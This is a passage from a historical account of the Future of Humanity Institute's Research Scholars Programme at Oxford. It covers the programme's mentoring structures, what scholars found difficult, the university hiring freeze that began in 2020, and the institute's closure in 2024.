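The managers had little formal power over scholars. Sandberg writes that firing anyone at the university was basically impossible, so FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. This let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that a scholar who lost focus would mostly get advice until the contract ended. In 2019, scholars' duties also included helping the director shape the programme's strategy, an unusual task for junior researchers.

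### From a promise to a timetable

In his 2018 recruiting text, Cotton-Barratt promised mentorship but did not say who would provide it or how often. There were only nine scholars, so a director who thought mentoring was a good use of his time could do much of it in conversation.

Mentoring and managing scholars was getting harder by mid-2019, with many more junior researchers about to arrive. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised for a project coordinator to monitor progress, plan research retreats and develop "scalable" processes for mentorship and research visits. Mentoring was presumably happening already, but through arrangements that wouldn't work for twice as many people.

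In August 2020 a forum user asked what help there was for scholars who struggled with the programme's freedom. Hadshar listed conversations with Cotton-Barratt and the project managers, support from other scholars, coaching, six-week project cycles, a major project, quarterly reviews and an advisory board. On its 2020–21 programme page, the Future of Humanity Institute also offered a personal advisor, regular seminars and weekly check-ins. Some of these may be older than the page, since Hadshar was answering in haste and may have left them out.

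| Support in 2020–21 | With whom, and how often | Purpose | Earliest known mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project cycle (optional) | A project supervisor, for six weeks, up to four times a year | Work on one discrete research project | August 2020 |
| Major project | A supervisor by default, for three to six months in the second year | Produce something tangibly useful | August 2020 |
| Personal advisor | One advisor, every fortnight | Discuss plans, get feedback and support | 2020–21 |
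| Quarterly review | An advisory board that the scholar chose | Review the scholar's work | August 2020 |
| Work-in-progress seminar | Other scholars, every fortnight | Discuss unfinished work | 2020–21 |
| Check-in | The programme, every week | Catch up and share updates | 2020–21 |
| Retreat | A group, occasionally | Explore a research area, or plan and reflect | Mid-2019 |

FHI placed RSP somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. In a doctorate, one supervisor usually judges the work, looks after the student and monitors progress, but FHI split up these jobs. A supervisor dealt with a single project, the personal advisor followed the scholar from one project to the next, and the board reviewed the past quarter. A scholar could therefore drop a subject without losing the person who knew them best, but there might be nobody who knew both the scholar and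 the subject well.

Scholars may have found it easier to admit a bad quarter to a board they had picked than to a manager, but they could also have picked people unlikely to ask awkward questions. One of Hadshar's respondents found their board "really useful" for choosing projects and planning further ahead.

Senior researchers also worked directly with scholars. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about FHI, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) credits the AI alignment specialist Owain Evans and two research scholars with an important benchmark of AI systems' truthfulness, which major developers still used when Ough was writing.

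### A scholar's two years

The scholar in this example is invented, and her timetable is reconstructed from the 2020–21 page, so earlier cohorts may not have had everything in it. She is a biology graduate who arrives in April, undecided between studying the early detection of epidemics and the history of arms control.

She spends the first month reading and talking to people, and sees her personal advisor every second week. In May she begins a project cycle on whether inspectors could have caught past violations of the treaty against biological weapons. Six weeks later she has written a short report and suspects that archival work bores her. She discusses both at her first quarterly review with her board, which is made up of a biosecurity researcher, a historian from another university and a fellow scholar. They suggest that she give the other subject an equally serious trial, so her next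 cycle is about detecting new pathogens in waste water. If she does all four cycles that year, they take 24 weeks, which leaves 28 for courses, reading, holidays and anything else she thinks worthwhile.

In her second year she spends five months on a major project, a costed plan for a monitoring network. She also visits collaborators abroad at the programme's expense and, if FHI's summer fellowship is running, spends part of the summer mentoring one of its fellows. FHI did not open the fellowship for applications in 2021. She has fewer meetings by now, because FHI thought people typically needed less structure over time. If a health ministry offers her a job in month 20, FHI will typically be happy for her to leave early.

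### What scholars found difficult

Hadshar's respondents wrote their answers when project cycles, reviews and boards were already in place, although some were describing earlier months. Of the six answers she published about problems on the programme, four were about a lack of structure, oversight or management.

The most detailed account came from someone who had expected to cope because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision. In hindsight, they had underestimated how much help they had received on the thesis. They had years of experience in the subject and a community of peers, their supervisor had indicated which theorem to prove, and a proof is either valid or not. On RSP they could use any method from any discipline, and they often lacked the experience to tell whether a paper was good or whether they were progressing at a reasonable pace.

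A project cycle helps with part of this, because it gives the scholar a deadline and someone who expects to see the result. It helps less when a scholar can't tell good work from bad, since a supervisor can pass on a standard only if the field has one. Another respondent was mapping possible paths to transformative AI, and in 2020 there were no settled results to check such a map against. FHI sought out neglected questions, so it could hardly avoid this difficulty by changing the schedule.

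A philosopher among the respondents would have liked more senior people who could give subject-specific guidance. This scholar sometimes felt academically isolated, even though the scholars' employer was a philosophy faculty with over 150 academic members, one of the largest in the world. Evidently a post in the faculty didn't bring much contact with its other members. A scholar with a different specialism sometimes felt the same way, and expected this to be common among people who hoped to study a narrow subject in depth.

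Scholars could visit outside specialists or put them on their boards, and FHI offered to help set up supervision. But FHI had chosen people for their breadth and let each go in a different direction, so few would have had a colleague in their own field. Bostrom did not routinely give guidance either. According to Ough, he worked into the small hours and staff seldom disturbed him; Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years.

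Two respondents missed working in a team, and one of them found Oxford a bit isolating. The lack of teamwork also followed from the programme's design, since people who choose their own projects don't usually share a goal. Although the programme could pay for travel, another respondent gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in their previous job, and concluded that a scholar needed a strong inner drive to seek out people beyond FHI.

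Some scholars also complained of having too much to do. One thought that talks, seminars and sessions had hurt their productivity, especially in the first year. Another struggled to protect time for projects because there were always interesting conversations to have, reading groups to attend and colleagues' drafts to comment on.

The formal timetable probably wasn't the main cause. In 2020–21 scholars had four regular meetings a fortnight: two check-ins, a seminar and a session with the advisor. If each lasted an hour, they took about 5 per cent of a 37.5-hour week. Optional events must have accounted for much of the rest, and those are hard to cut when people enjoy them. The complaint is compatible with the one about structure, because a scholar can have a week full of seminars without anyone to tell them whether their project is any good.

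### The environment

FHI expected scholars to get less from the programme's formal structure than from its environment: a culture of open disagreement and kindness to people in difficulty, a well-equipped office with shared lunches, and introductions to other researchers. Scholars ran reading groups and salons themselves, and FHI encouraged them to adjust any structure that didn't suit them.

Some of Hadshar's answers support this view. One scholar hadn't expected people to be so open about their motivations and mental states, which they found very unlike the corporate world. Another praised the "amazing lunch conversations". But a third disliked the gaps in age and research experience within the cohort, and needed time to get used to the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", its emphasis on judging actions by their results.

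Sandberg quotes an FHI member who thought the institute's success came from rare people and a particular culture, not from any management process. Sandberg's own view is more mixed, since he thinks FHI needed more internal structure as it grew and somewhat failed to develop it gracefully. RSP, with its reviews and check-ins, was probably one of the better-organised parts of the institute.

The programme relied on its surroundings, which made it vulnerable when the pandemic sent everyone home in March 2020, about six months after the second cohort arrived in Oxford. The formal supports were much easier to move online than everyday contact with colleagues. On its 2020–21 page, FHI promised daily lunches only "once the office is open". FHI later moved from Littlegate House, where more than a dozen researchers used to squeeze into a tiny kitchen for lunch, to Trajan House on the edge of the city,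 which it shared with effective altruism organisations. According to Ough, senior staff came in less often there than before.

### The freeze and the third cohort

Only the university could employ the scholars that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) chose. In its closing statement, FHI blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for a freeze on fundraising and hiring that began in 2020. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, dates it to late 2020 and says it covered new research scholars, though negotiations occasionally eased it. The freeze was one reason much of the 2018 grant went unspent.

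The third cohort seems to have been admitted just before it, or through an exception. FHI had planned its interviews for 6 to 8 October 2020, and in March 2021 Times Higher Education still expected the new scholars to start in April. There is no sign of a fourth cohort. FHI had expected to take applications again in 2021, and Open Philanthropy recommended its two-year grant for early-career programmes that year, so a lack of money wasn't the obstacle. Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university.

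Even without a freeze, working through the faculty was slow. One FHI administrator needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The delays affected work that FHI counted among the programme's highlights, including a COVID-19 forecasting project led by Jan Kulveit. A philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the expansion never happened. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers.

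### Two sides of the dispute with Oxford

Most of this account comes from FHI's own people, and the university has said much less. In the student newspaper Cherwell's report on the closure, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a university spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Neither statement mentions the freeze. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, he received the same statement the Oxford Times had.

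Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. Bostrom had asked whether the decision was related to a racist email he wrote in 1996, which he had published with an apology in January 2023. He says the university told him it was not. Some FHI staff thought relations had worsened when Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

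The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big-picture questions in the same faculty, outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to recognise as normal research. The faculty evidently tolerated a broadly similar institute, so it is more likely that FHI's own conduct was part of the explanation.

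Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

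The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and continued as an independent organisation. RSP would have had more to lose by leaving, since university employment came with visa support and an affiliation that at least one scholar valued. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

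### Later assessments

In August 2020, an outsider who worked with several scholars commented on Hadshar's post, predicting that in five years alumni would call the programme a prestigious line on a CV. The commenter also thought the alumni network would probably become very valuable as RSP grew. Hadshar agreed that much of the value would appear only afterwards, but thought the amount was quite uncertain. RSP stopped growing within months of the prediction. Five years have now passed, and no systematic study of its alumni is known.

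The available assessments are praise and criticism from individuals. Sandberg regrets the loss of FHI's junior researchers more than almost any other effect of the freeze, and writes that they have "gone on to great things". Ough, writing in 2025, calls RSP a revolving door of young talent and reports that Cotton-Barratt was renowned at FHI for spotting people with potential and steering them into productive research.

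Carla Zoe Cremer, the former scholar who co-wrote *Artificial Canaries*, is much more critical of the institute. She told Ough that much of FHI's research was poor and had perhaps even harmed the understanding of global risk, because it treated AI, pandemics and other dangers separately instead of studying the institutions and incentives that produce them all. She also thought Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but unsuited to the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage. Cotton-Barratt, who had hired her, had made a gentler version of this complaint about Bostrom in his resignation letter.
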